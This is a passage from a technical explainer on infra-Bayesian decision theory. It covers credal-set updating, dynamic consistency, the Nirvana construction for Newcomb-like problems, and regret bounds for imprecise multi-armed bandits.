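| 0 | 60 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If yellow pays 1, the worst-case value is 1/3 for betting on red and 2/3 for betting on black, so the agent bets on black, as planned. The lowest constant is 0 and a reward of 1 already has value 1, so renormalising changes nothing. If yellow pays 0, the worst-case value is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent bets on red, again as planned. In this case a reward of 1 has a value of 1/3, because the worst case is the urn without black balls. Renormalising divides by 1/3, which gives red a value of 1 and black a value of 0.

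For payments in between, red guarantees 1/3 and black guarantees 2*y*/3, so the agent switches from red to black when *y* passes 1/2.

The updated state is an odd kind of belief because it depends on the rewards as well as the evidence. Its renormalised values are not worst-case probabilities in the usual sense. The evidence is the same in both games, but when yellow pays 0, the agent acts as if the ball were certainly red, although the urn may hold twice as many black balls as red ones. When yellow pays 1, it acts as if red had a probability of 1/3 and black 2/3, because the urn with 60 black balls is then a worst case for every possible reward function.

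The scale factor also works differently from a Bayesian likelihood, which gives more weight to the urns that made the evidence probable. When yellow pays 0, the infra-Bayesian agent's worst case is the urn that made the evidence least probable, because that urn offered the smallest chance of winning anything. The agent still guards against drawing a yellow ball even after learning that the ball isn't yellow.

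### Bayes' rule as a special case

We can write the whole update as one formula. Let V(*f*) be the value, under the original infradistribution, of receiving *f* if *L* occurs and *g* if it doesn't. The updated value of *f* is

(V(*f*) − V(0)) / (V(1) − V(0)).

If the agent has a single distribution P, then V(*f*) = P(*L*) × E_P[*f* | *L*] + *c*, where *c* is the expected reward from outside *L*. Since *c* is the same for every action the agent can take after observing *L*, it cancels in both differences. P(*L*) then cancels in their ratio, which leaves E_P[*f* | *L*], the ordinary conditional expectation. For example, if the urn certainly held 40 black balls and 20 yellow ones, the agent would value black at 4/7 and red at 3/7 whatever yellow paid.

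With a credal set, each distribution has its own constant, and the worst distribution for one action may not be the worst for another. The constants then no longer cancel when actions are compared.

A prior over several infradistributions also updates much like a Bayesian prior. The agent updates each hypothesis *i* separately, multiplies its weight by Vᵢ(1) − Vᵢ(0), and then rescales the weights to sum to one. When a hypothesis is a single probability distribution, this difference is the probability of the evidence. In general, it measures how much is still at stake for the agent under that hypothesis.

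Suppose the agent gives equal weight to the urn of unknown composition and to an urn with exactly 30 black and 30 yellow balls, and then learns that the ball isn't yellow. If yellow pays 0, the difference is 1/3 for the unknown urn and 2/3 for the known one, so the unknown urn's weight falls to 1/3. If yellow pays 1, the differences are 1 and 2/3, and its weight rises to 3/5.

A hypothesis gets a weight of zero if nothing is at stake under it. For example, suppose a hypothesis says that anything could happen, and some history that the evidence has ruled out was worth 0. That history is the hypothesis's worst case whatever the agent does now, so the agent plans using its other hypotheses. If nothing is at stake under any hypothesis, the update requires dividing by zero and fails, much as Bayes' rule fails for evidence of probability zero.

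### What the consistency theorem requires

The formula also shows why the update is dynamically consistent. V(0) and V(1) don't depend on what the agent does after observing *L*, and their difference is positive whenever the update is defined. One continuation therefore has a higher updated value than another exactly when the plan containing it had a higher value in advance. If the update is undefined, all continuations were equally good in advance, so the agent has no earlier preference among them to violate. Updating on one observation and then the next gives the same result as updating on both at once.

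Consistency therefore almost follows from the definition. The theorem puts no condition on the shape of the credal set, but it requires *g* to be the agent's actual reward function, applied to what the agent would have done in the excluded histories. In the urn example, the payment for yellow was fixed. Usually the agent would also have had choices in the excluded histories, and the constant depends on those choices.

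In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa, an agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". In the environment COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 1/2 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in.

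Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent counts only what can still happen, the worst case is 0 for either answer. But suppose it also counts the tails branch, where it would have said "tails". That branch adds a constant 1/2 in COPY and 1/4 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" is then worth 1 in COPY and 1/4 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth 1/2 and 3/4. The worst case is 1/4 for "heads" and 1/2 for "tails", so the agent says "tails".

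If the agent would have said "heads" on tails, the constants are 0 and 1/4. The worst case is 1/4 for saying "heads" and 0 for saying "tails", so the best answer switches to "heads". This agent gets only 1/4, although the best overall plan guarantees 1/2. The theorem ensures that the agent continues in the best way given its policy elsewhere, but this doesn't make up for that policy being bad.

An agent could achieve the same consistency without updating, by choosing a complete policy at the start and following it. As adamShimi explains, the advantage of updating is that the agent can work out its decisions as they arise. But it must still calculate what it would have earned in the histories that did not happen, and the update rule does not simplify that calculation.

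### Epstein and Schneider's condition

Economists had already found a way to keep separate conditioning. In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2002) start from Gilboa and Schmeidler's maximin rule and add an axiom that, at any point, the agent cares only about outcomes that are still possible. They prove that, under these assumptions, the agent is dynamically consistent if and only if it conditions each distribution separately and its credal set is "rectangular".

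A set of probability distributions is rectangular if the agent's uncertainty about the next observation can be combined freely with its uncertainty about what follows. Any member of the set can supply the probabilities of the next observation, and for each possible observation, any other member can supply the conditional probabilities of later events. The resulting distribution must also belong to the set.

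The urn fails this test. The probability of "not yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of red given "not yellow" has the same range, but the two are linked because there are always 30 red balls. If "not yellow" has a probability of 1/3, every ball that isn't yellow must be red. A rectangular set would have to contain every combination of the two probabilities. Taking 1/3 for both gives red a probability of 1/9, as if the urn held 10 red balls, and taking 1 for both makes every ball red.

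One can always enlarge a set until it is rectangular, which makes the agent consistent. But in the enlarged set, the plan to bet on black guarantees nothing when yellow pays 1, because all the balls might be red. The plan to bet on red still guarantees 1/3, so the agent now prefers red from the start. It has become consistent by ignoring what it knew about the number of red balls. Epstein and Schneider find the same reversal in their version of the urn, where between 15 and 45 balls have one of the two uncertain colours, and they accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in such settings.

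They argue that most economic applications are not like this, because people naturally describe their uncertainty one step at a time. If each step of a random walk goes up with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, regardless of earlier steps, the set is automatically rectangular. The same is true of a robust MDP with a separate set of transition probabilities for each state and action, if the opponent can choose again at each step. The set for a coin with a fixed but unknown bias is not rectangular, because the smallest rectangular set that contains it also allows the bias to change between tosses.

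Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which information arrives. If the announcement in the urn game were "red" or "not red", the original set would be rectangular, because the probability of red is always 1/3 and the split between black and yellow is unrestricted. The infra-Bayesian update does not require the set to be rectangular.

Some earlier work in economics let the update depend on a plan. Epstein and Schneider describe a method from Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent's work on robust control, in which the agent considers all models within a certain distance of a reference model. It finds the model that is worst for its optimal plan and, after each observation, uses that model to set how far the remaining models may lie from the reference. The agent then keeps to its chosen plan, but its ranking of other plans can still reverse.

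The two approaches disagree about Epstein and Schneider's axiom. The axiom is natural, because once the agent knows the ball is not yellow, what yellow would have paid seems irrelevant. The infra-Bayesian update violates the axiom, which lets the agent keep both its original credal set and the plan that was best for that set. If the set is already rectangular, the agent can satisfy the axiom without giving up either, and it can plan backwards from the end without tracking what might have happened.

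## Environments that respond to the agent's policy

So far, histories that didn't happen have mattered only for judging a plan. In some problems, what the agent would have done in those histories also affects what it observes. In a thought experiment called "counterfactual mugging", a mugger who predicts the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, he asks the agent for $100. On tails, he gives the agent $10,000 if and only if he predicts that it would have paid on heads. A policy of paying has an expected gain of ½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing gains nothing. However, an agent that has already seen the coin land heads only loses $100 by paying.

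An ordinary environment cannot describe this mugger, because it determines the probability of the next observation from the history alone. After tails, an agent that would have paid has the same history as one that would have refused, so the environment must give both the same chance of receiving the $10,000.

### Laws and their classes

A hypothesis about the mugger has to take the whole policy as input. A law Λ assigns each policy π a credal set Λ(π) over destinies, and the agent picks the policy π with the best worst case in Λ(π). Kosoy and Appel distinguish three classes.

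A causal law comes from a set of ordinary environments. Λ(π) contains the distributions that π produces in each of them, so the policy affects these distributions only through the actions the agent takes. For example, the hypothesis "every odd-numbered bit is 0" is a causal law.

A pseudocausal law starts from a set of distributions over destinies that is the same for every policy. For each policy, the law keeps the destinies that agree with the policy and treats every destiny that conflicts with it as the best possible outcome. Counterfactual mugging fits this pattern, with a set that has one distribution in which the agent pays on heads and receives $10,000 on tails, and another in which it refuses on heads and receives nothing on tails.

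Acausal laws can depend on the policy in any way that meets some mild technical conditions. They include the other two classes and some problems that neither can represent, such as a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

### The Nirvana construction

Kosoy and Appel count a conflict as the best possible outcome. This seems strange, but it lets them replace dependence on the policy with Knightian uncertainty over ordinary environments. The construction has three steps.

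1. For each policy the predictor might foresee, write down an environment in which it has foreseen that policy. This environment responds only to actions, because the prediction is now a fixed part of it.
2. In each environment, let any action that contradicts the prediction lead to an imaginary state, "Nirvana", with the greatest possible reward.
3. Put all these environments into one set and apply the maximin rule.

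In effect, Murphy now chooses the prediction. He has no reason to choose one that the agent is certain to contradict, since contradicting it would give the agent the greatest possible reward.

Newcomb's problem is the simplest case. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. Omega, a perfect predictor, has put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box.

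| Agent's policy | Omega foresaw one box | Omega foresaw both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box. Without Nirvana, it would be uncertain about what is in the opaque box. Taking one box could then yield nothing, while taking both would yield at least $1,000, so the agent would take both.

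Newcomb's problem doesn't strictly need this construction. Gelb (2025) points out in *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* that the resulting law is equivalent to an ordinary environment in which taking one box leads to a full box and taking both leads to an empty one. This environment has the right probabilities even though its causal order is wrong.

The construction matters more in counterfactual mugging and in another of Gelb's examples, "XOR blackmail". A house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cause $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the owner would pay him. He sends a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if exactly one of two statements is true: there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't pay. An owner who would pay therefore gets the letter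 whenever there are no termites, and an owner who would refuse gets it only when there are termites.

In both problems, the agent may contradict a wrong prediction in only some outcomes. The table below gives each contradiction the payoff of the best ordinary outcome, which is $10,000 for the mugging and $0 for the blackmail.

| Problem | Policy | Expected value if predicted correctly | Expected value if predicted wrongly | Worst case |
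|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | pay | $4,950 | $5,000 | $4,950 |
| Counterfactual mugging | refuse | $0 | $10,000 | $0 |
| XOR blackmail | pay | −$10,990 | $0 | −$10,990 |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | −$10,000 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |

For example, suppose the mugger wrongly predicts that a paying agent will refuse. On heads, the agent contradicts him by paying, which counts as $10,000, and on tails it gets nothing. The average is $5,000, so Murphy prefers the correct prediction. The agent pays the mugger and refuses the blackmailer, which is the best policy in each case.

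The two standard decision theories each fail on at least one of these three problems. Causal decision theory counts only what an action brings about, so an agent that follows it refuses to pay the blackmailer but takes both boxes. Evidential decision theory treats an action as evidence about the world, so an agent that follows it takes one box but also pays the blackmailer, because paying is a sign that there are no termites. Under either theory, the agent refuses to pay the mugger.

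### Where the agent departs from updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends the policy that looks best before any observation, taking into account how the world responds to that policy. The overview of the original *Infra-Bayesianism* sequence presents the theory as leading naturally to an implementation of UDT. This holds for the three problems above, but the construction fails when a wrong prediction prevents the situation that would test it.

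Suppose both of Omega's boxes are transparent. Omega puts the million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. A policy must now specify what the agent does if it sees the second box full and what it does if it sees the box empty.

| If the box is empty | If the box is full | Actual result | Worst case under the construction |
|---|---|---|---|
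| takes one | takes one | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| takes one | takes both | $0 | $0 |
| takes both | takes one | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| takes both | takes both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

UDT recommends taking only one box when it is full. But suppose an agent follows the policy in the third row, and Murphy picks the environment in which Omega predicted the policy in the fourth row. The box is empty, and the agent takes both boxes, as predicted. Omega was wrong about what the agent would do with a full box, but the agent never sees one, so it never reaches Nirvana. The two policies therefore have the same worst case, and the agent has no reason to prefer the better one.

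The failure comes from the event that Omega's choice depends on, not from the boxes being transparent. In another version, Omega leaves the second box empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. The construction finds the best policy here, which is to take one box if the second is empty and both if it is full, earning $1,001,000. If Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would take both on seeing the second box empty, the agent sees it empty and contradicts the prediction by taking one.

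Gelb calls the condition that separates these cases pseudocausality. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that any policy whose possible destinies all agree with π* is also optimal. The first transparent version isn't pseudocausal. Always taking both boxes leads to only one destiny, in which the agent sees an empty box, takes both and gets $1,000. This destiny agrees with the optimal policy in the third row, yet always taking both boxes isn't optimal. The two policies differ only when the box is full, which has probability zero if the agent always takes both. The policy in the first row is also optimal, but the second row rules it out as π* in the same way.

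### Contradictions as missing probability

Gelb's treatment uses "fuzzy" infra-Bayesianism, which does not need an imaginary state. Its basic object is a contribution, which is like a probability distribution except that the numbers it assigns to outcomes may add up to less than one. The missing part is the probability of a logical contradiction. For example, if the mugger predicts that the agent will pay, but the agent would refuse, the contribution gives ½ to "tails, $10,000" and 0 to heads.

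Gelb works with losses from 0 to 1 instead of rewards, and the agent minimises its highest expected loss. The missing probability adds no loss, so a contradiction automatically counts as the best possible outcome. We can translate this into the a-measures of the infra-Bayesian update. If a contribution has total probability λ, and μ is the same contribution rescaled to add up to one, its value for a reward function *r* = 1 − loss is

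λE_μ[*r*] + (1 − λ).

This is an a-measure with constant 1 − λ, so Nirvana's reward has become the constant term.

A closed convex set of contributions is a "supracontribution" if it contains zero and every contribution smaller than one of its members. The name "fuzzy" comes from the fact that a probability distribution can belong to such a set to a degree, which is the largest factor by which one can scale the distribution and stay inside the set. An ordinary credal set is the special case in which each distribution belongs either completely or not at all.

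To model a predictor, Gelb uses a decision process whose state records the predicted policy and the observations so far. If the agent's action matches the prediction, the problem determines the probabilities of the next observation. If the action contradicts the prediction, the process stops and its probability disappears. At the end of each episode, the predictor makes a new prediction, with complete Knightian uncertainty about what it will be.

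Repeating the problem in this way lets the agent learn it. If the process is one of the agent's hypotheses, the agent can have low regret in the repeated Newcomb problem only if it eventually takes one box. Gelb also states a general theorem for pseudocausal problems, which gives the precise sense in which the agent matches UDT. As the agent gives more and more weight to future episodes, the best loss it can guarantee in the process converges to the best loss in the original problem, and policies that are optimal for the process in this limit are also optimal for the original problem.

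The theorem doesn't cover the first transparent version, but it does once a small amount of noise is added. Suppose that when Omega foresees the agent taking both boxes on seeing the second one full, it still fills that box with a probability of 1%. An agent that would take only the full box now has a 1% chance of contradicting each wrong prediction. In a single episode, this isn't enough to change the agent's choice. But a contradiction removes the probability of the entire run, including its earlier episodes, so a hundred wrong predictions in a row go uncontradicted with a probability of only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Murphy does the most damage with about a hundred wrong predictions, and the agent then loses the equivalent of about 37 episodes' winnings, however long the game lasts. As the number of episodes grows, the average loss per episode approaches zero, and the agent learns to take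 only the second box when it is full.

This repair requires a patient agent. If Omega filled the box by mistake only once in a million times, the repair would take about 370,000 episodes by the same calculation. It does not solve the problem if Omega is a perfect predictor.

A reader of Gelb's article pointed out that contributions correspond one-to-one to the weighted probability distributions that Halpern and Leung studied earlier. The reply was that Halpern and Leung minimise the largest weighted regret, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent maximises its worst weighted reward, and that the infra-Bayesian approach works better for learning in Markov decision processes.

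### Learners that value actions instead of policies

Standard reinforcement learning gives different results in such environments. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies decision processes whose rewards and transitions can depend directly on the agent's policy. In its motivating example, a self-driving car drives carefully on randomly chosen days, other drivers treat it the same every day, and careful driving looks good. But if other drivers know the car always drives carefully, they cut in front of it, and its journeys take longer.

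The learners in their analysis are value-based: they estimate the future reward of each action in each state, and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box with probability *p*, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. A full box is worth 10, and the transparent box adds 5. Taking one box therefore earns 10*p* on average and taking both earns 10*p* + 5, so both boxes look better by 5 whatever the policy. But the policy as a whole earns

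*p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*)(10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*,

which is highest when the agent always takes one box. If a learner keeps exploring and settles on a policy, it must be the policy of taking both, which earns 5 instead of 10.

Bell and colleagues prove in general that if a learner's estimates become accurate and it ends up choosing the actions with the highest estimates, it can converge only to a "ratifiable" policy. A policy is ratifiable if all the actions it takes are optimal given that the agent follows that policy. Such a policy exists if rewards and transitions depend continuously on the policy, but the learner may never converge to it. In "Death in Damascus", Death predicts which of two cities the agent will choose and goes there. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability ½. A learner that always favours one action, apart from occasional exploration, can't converge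 to this policy.

Other learners choose actions with probabilities that depend smoothly on the estimates. In simulations of an asymmetric Death in Damascus, these learners reliably found the optimal policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. They did not appear to settle on a policy in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copied their probabilities, where a loss scored -10 and a win scored 1. Bell and colleagues conjecture that they never settle in this game, but have not proved it.

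Value-based learners differ less from infra-Bayesian agents on Newcomb's problem than they appear to, because the predictor of Bell and colleagues foresees only the agent's probabilities. They note that if the predictor foresaw the action itself, as Gelb's does, the problem would be an ordinary Markov decision process. A value-based learner would then get the million whenever it tried taking one box, and would learn to take one box. The two approaches differ more clearly in repeated counterfactual mugging. After heads, paying always costs $100 and refusing costs nothing, so a value-based learner learns to refuse and never collects the $10,000.

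The important difference is that the infra-Bayesian agent evaluates whole policies. An agent can do this without using sets of probabilities. Bell and colleagues cite earlier learners that assign values directly to policies and converge on the best one they consider. Aryal and colleagues take the 2021 results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and test their own agent on a simulated Newcomb problem.

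Death in Damascus also shows that Kosoy and Appel's restriction to deterministic policies can make an agent do worse. Under that restriction the agent always dies, but if it could choose by flipping a coin that Death can't predict, it would have an even chance of survival.

### Is Nirvana a trick?

A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* suspected that Nirvana is just evidential decision theory in another form, since an evidential agent that assigns zero probability to worlds where Omega is wrong would also take one box. The reply in the comments was that the two agree exactly in Newcomb's problem but differ in other problems. They do differ in counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail.

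The same discussion showed that Nirvana depends on the maximin rule. An agent that judged policies by their best case could solve Newcomb's problem equally well if contradictions led to an infinitely bad outcome. Nirvana's reward is therefore a way to make the worst-case calculation ignore environments that the agent's policy rules out, not a prediction of something good. The reward also follows from a mathematical convention. If a policy rules out every distribution in a set, the worst case is the minimum of an empty set, which mathematicians set to the highest possible value.

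A more practical worry is that the agent will seek contradictions, where its action differs from the one its hypothesis predicts. Suppose the left road is worth 0.4 and the right road 0.5, but a cosmic ray occasionally reverses the agent's decision and damages it, making the outcome worth 0. The agent's only hypothesis assigns 99.9% probability to going left undamaged and 0.1% to going right because of a ray. An evidential agent goes left, because going right would be a sign of damage. If contradictions count as 1, going left is worth 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.4006, and going right is worth 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 × 1 = 0.999. The agent therefore goes right, but only because its hypothesis made this unlikely. For the same reason, it might take a disastrous action that its hypothesis almost ruled out.

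The remedy is to predict the agent's choice with more than one distribution. Suppose the hypothesis contains two distributions, one in which the agent intends to go left and one in which it intends to go right, each with a 0.1% chance that a ray reverses the decision. The worst-case values are then 0.4006 for left and 0.5005 for right, so the agent goes right for a good reason. The Nirvana construction already includes this safeguard, because it has an environment for every policy the predictor might foresee.

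The size of Nirvana's reward also matters. If it were infinite, the agent would solve the noisy transparent problem in a single episode, because even a 1% chance of exposing a wrong prediction would outweigh everything else. But an infinite reward would let one badly built hypothesis dominate the agent's prior. Suppose a hypothesis with a weight of 0.1 wrongly rules out some policy, and all the other hypotheses give that policy a value of 0. With a maximum reward of 1, the mistake adds only 0.1 to the policy's value. With an infinite reward, the agent would choose that policy regardless of the other hypotheses.

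Gelb describes infra-Bayesian decision theory as an approximation to functional decision theory, which is related to UDT and gives the best answer in all of these examples. Gelb claims that the infra-Bayesian version has the advantage of being defined precisely enough to run as code in a learning agent. I agree that this is an advantage, but running the definition directly would be feasible only for very small problems. With two actions and two possible observations per step, there are 2¹⁰²³ deterministic policies for an episode of ten steps, and the construction needs a prediction for each. Infra-Bayesian physicalism instead compares policies by considering what the agent's own program might output.

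## What an infra-Bayesian agent can learn, and how fast

An agent with several hypotheses has to act to find out which of them it can rely on. Regret measures how much reward it loses by having to learn this, and a regret bound is an upper limit on that loss for every hypothesis in a given class. The main infra-Bayesian bounds cover two simplified kinds of problem: bandits, which offer the same choices in every round, and problems made up of short episodes that each start afresh.

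### Regret against a guarantee

If a hypothesis is a set B of environments, the infra-Bayesian regret of a policy π is

Reg(π, B) = max_π′ min { V(μ, π′) : μ ∈ B } − min { V(μ, π) : μ ∈ B }.

The first term is the benchmark, the most an agent could guarantee itself if it knew from the start that the truth lay in B. The second is what the agent's own policy guarantees. In the bit-prediction game, the benchmark is half a point per round. An agent that abstains for 20 rounds before relying on the odd bits misses 10 guaranteed points, which is its total regret.

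The best response to the actual environment was already a poor benchmark in that game because the even bits are unpredictable, and in longer episodes an agent may have no practical way to match it. Suppose an episode consists of 30 choices between two actions, and the agent knows only that the final reward lies between 0 and 1. The environment could then be a combination lock, which gives a reward of 1 for a single secret sequence and 0 for all others. The best response earns 1 per episode, but there are about a billion sequences to try, so every agent would have very large regret against it. No agent has any regret if the benchmark is instead the most that an agent can guarantee, which is 0 here. Appel and Kosoy (2025) give a similar reason for their choice of benchmark in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, citing a theorem on robust MDPs in which regret against the best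 action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

The lower benchmark is more demanding than it looks because several hypotheses can be true at once, and a good learner must have low regret for all of them. Appel and Kosoy point out that the learner's average reward must therefore come close to or exceed the highest guarantee of any true hypothesis in the class. If the bits in the game alternate, and "the bits alternate" is in the class, the learner must earn nearly a full point per round.

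### Learnability and traps

A class of hypotheses is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each time horizon, whose average regret per round approaches zero for every hypothesis in the class as the horizon grows. Appel and Kosoy use a stricter definition, which requires the total regret over *T* rounds for the worst hypothesis in the class to grow no faster than *T*ᵖ, for some *p* below 1.

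If a class of hypotheses is learnable, an agent that maximises a prior-weighted average of worst cases, as in the weighted mixtures described earlier, learns every hypothesis to which it gives positive weight, though it may learn the improbable ones slowly. Suppose some policy has an average regret of at most 0.001 for every hypothesis. The agent maximises the weighted value, so its policy has a prior-weighted regret of at most 0.001. Regret is never negative under this definition, so no single hypothesis can contribute more than 0.001 to the weighted sum. A hypothesis with a weight of 1% therefore has a regret of at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1.

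Some classes are not learnable. In an example from *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, the agent starts by choosing between two moves. One leads to Heaven, with the best possible result in every later round, and the other leads to Hell, with the worst. A second environment swaps where the two moves lead. If the agent has probability *q* of choosing the move that leads to Heaven in the first environment, its average regret is about 1 − *q* in that environment and *q* in the second. One of these is at least 1/2, however long the game lasts. The opening move is a trap, an action with irrevocable consequences, and the agent can't find out where it leads without making it.

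Credal sets do not solve this problem. If both environments are in a single set, a deterministic agent can guarantee nothing, so the benchmark falls to the level of Hell. Every policy then has zero regret, and the class is learnable only in a useless sense. According to *Performance guarantees*, neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of what an agent should do where there may be traps. The results below do not address this question because they concern bandit problems, where each option keeps its guarantee however badly the agent has chosen before, and episodic problems, where the agent starts afresh after each episode.

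This is a serious restriction for a theory that is supposed to apply to agents in the real world, where many mistakes are irreversible.

### Bandits with a credal set for each arm

In a multi-armed bandit problem, the agent chooses one of several options, called arms, in each round and observes the outcome. In the standard stochastic version, each arm has a fixed but unknown reward distribution. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) instead gives each arm a fixed but unknown credal set. In each round, nature can draw the outcome from any distribution in the chosen arm's set, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far.

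One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets the traffic lights at two junctions. Residents drive to the beach through one junction or to the cinema through the other, and a cross road runs through both. The expected daily numbers of leisure trips and cross-road trips are both constant, but the city knows neither. The split between beach and cinema can change in any way from day to day, even in response to the lights.

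If a light is red for *r* seconds and green for *g*, a driver meets a red light with probability *r*/(*r* + *g*) and then waits *r*/2 seconds on average. The expected wait is therefore *r*²/(2(*r* + *g*)). In the worst case, all leisure traffic goes through the junction with the longer wait, so the city gets the best guarantee by setting both junctions the same way.

The right setting still depends on the two unknown volumes. If both directions get 20 seconds of green, every driver waits 5 seconds per junction on average. If leisure traffic gets 30 seconds, its wait falls to 4 seconds, but traffic on the cross road waits 9 seconds at each of its two junctions. With ten leisure trips for every cross-road trip, the change lowers the total wait of all drivers, divided by the number of leisure trips, from 6 seconds to 5.8. With only two leisure trips for every cross-road trip, it raises that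 figure from 10 seconds to 13. The city therefore has to learn the volumes, but it does not have to predict where people will go.

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB (for "imprecise upper confidence bound"), works as follows.

1. Start with a list of all the hypotheses in the class.
2. Find the hypothesis on the list with the highest guaranteed reward, and the arm that achieves it.
3. Choose that arm repeatedly and average the outcomes, until the average is precise enough to shorten the list substantially.
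4. Delete the hypotheses that fit the average too badly, and return to step 2. After τ uses of the arm, the permitted error is proportional to 1/√τ.

The agent is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what nature will do within it. As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, which is very likely, the guarantee chosen in step 2 is at least as high as the true hypothesis's guarantee. If the average outcome meets the chosen guarantee, the agent has lost nothing compared with the benchmark, even if the chosen hypothesis is false. If the average outcome falls short, it contradicts the hypothesis, and the agent deletes that hypothesis from the list.

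Up to logarithmic factors, the expected regret over *N* rounds is at most of the order of

R S⁻¹ D_Z² D_W^(5/6) √N + D_Z² C.

| Parameter | What it measures |
|---|---|
| D_Z | The dimension of the space of hypotheses, roughly the number of unknown quantities to learn |
| D_W | The number of independent linear equations that a hypothesis imposes on an arm's expected outcome |
| R | The largest size of a hypothesis, on a scale that reflects how unevenly the arms reveal differences between hypotheses |
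| S | The sine of the smallest angle between a credal set and the boundary of the possible outcomes |
| C | The difference between the highest and the lowest reward |

Total regret grows as √N, so average regret per round shrinks as 1/√N, and the agent needs four times as many rounds to halve the average. This is the same rate as for ordinary stochastic bandits.

S, the least familiar parameter, depends on the angle at which a credal set meets the edge of the region of possible outcomes. The credal set can be pictured as the part of a plane that lies inside this region. If the plane meets the edge at a shallow angle, a small shift of the plane moves the end of the credal set a long way, so a small error in the measured averages can cause a large error in the guaranteed reward. This is not a problem in many natural cases. For example, if the outcome is a sequence of *n* observations, and each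 hypothesis fixes some of the conditional probabilities and leaves the rest open, then S = 1 and R is at most 4*n*.

Kosoy also proves that any bound in terms of these parameters must depend on D_Z, R and S. Whether it must also depend on D_W remains open. The exponents are probably too high. Ordinary linear bandits are a special case, and for them this bound grows with the square of the dimension, while the best known bound grows linearly.

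The most important restriction is that hypotheses must consist of linear *equations* about expected outcomes. "The two kinds of leisure trip add up to a constant" is allowed, but "this arm's average reward is at least 0.7" isn't. Kosoy shows that inequalities can be much harder to learn. In a family of examples with *D*-dimensional arms, the regret approaches a growth rate of at least N^((D−3)/(D−1)) as the hypotheses turn into inequalities. For *D* = 11 this is N^0.8, and for *D* = 101 it is N^0.98, which is hardly better than not learning at all. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses are often most natural as inequalities, such as an upper limit on the probability of an accident, so the restriction excludes many of them.

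Kosoy's analysis does not consider computing time, so nobody knows in general when the algorithm is efficient. Step 2 alone requires searching all the remaining hypotheses for the best guarantee. The setting is also much simpler than reinforcement learning, because the agent's actions do not change any lasting state that its later choices depend on.

### Comparison with adversarial bandits

The theory of adversarial bandits already deals with rewards that follow no fixed distribution. It defines regret as the gap between the agent's total reward and that of the best single arm in hindsight. With *K* arms and *N* rounds, the best algorithms keep regret to the order of √(KN) for any sequence of rewards.

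If the number of arms is small, this is the stronger guarantee. Under a true hypothesis, the maximin arm has at least its guaranteed expected reward in every round, so the best arm in hindsight does at least as well over the whole game. An agent with low regret in hindsight therefore also has low infra-Bayesian regret. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, the benchmark in hindsight is one win per round. The maximin benchmark is 0, and an infra-Bayesian learner is guaranteed to beat it only if its class contains a hypothesis about the opponent, such as "always plays rock".

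Infra-Bayesian bounds become useful when there are too many arms to try. Adversarial bounds for infinitely many arms require the reward to depend on the arm in some regular way, for example linearly. The traffic example breaks this requirement, because drivers might all switch from the beach to the cinema once a red light exceeds some threshold. Kosoy requires only that the set of possible responses vary regularly with the arm, so the actual response can change abruptly within that set.

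IUCB also has a better growth rate in one finite case, where the worst expected reward of the best arm exceeds the best expected reward of every inferior arm by some margin *g*, whichever hypothesis is true. The regret then grows only with the logarithm of *N*, which no algorithm can achieve for adversarial bandits in general. Kosoy applies a version of this result to repeated zero-sum games with unknown payoffs. But the bound contains the number of possible pairs of moves raised to the power 17/3, which is about 2,600 even if each player has only two moves, so the advantage would show only in extremely long games.

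Another way to relax realizability is to add a term to the regret bound that grows with the distance between the real environment and the agent's hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy object that this typically requires a hypothesis to be approximately right in every state, whereas realistic approximations are often accurate only in a particular region. A credal set can be narrow where the agent has a good model and wide elsewhere.

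### The decision-estimation coefficient

Appel and Kosoy aim for a general theory of which hypothesis classes an agent can learn. They start from the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 for hypotheses that are single distributions. An agent should choose actions that either earn a good reward or help to distinguish between hypotheses. The coefficient measures how far it must fall short of both aims.

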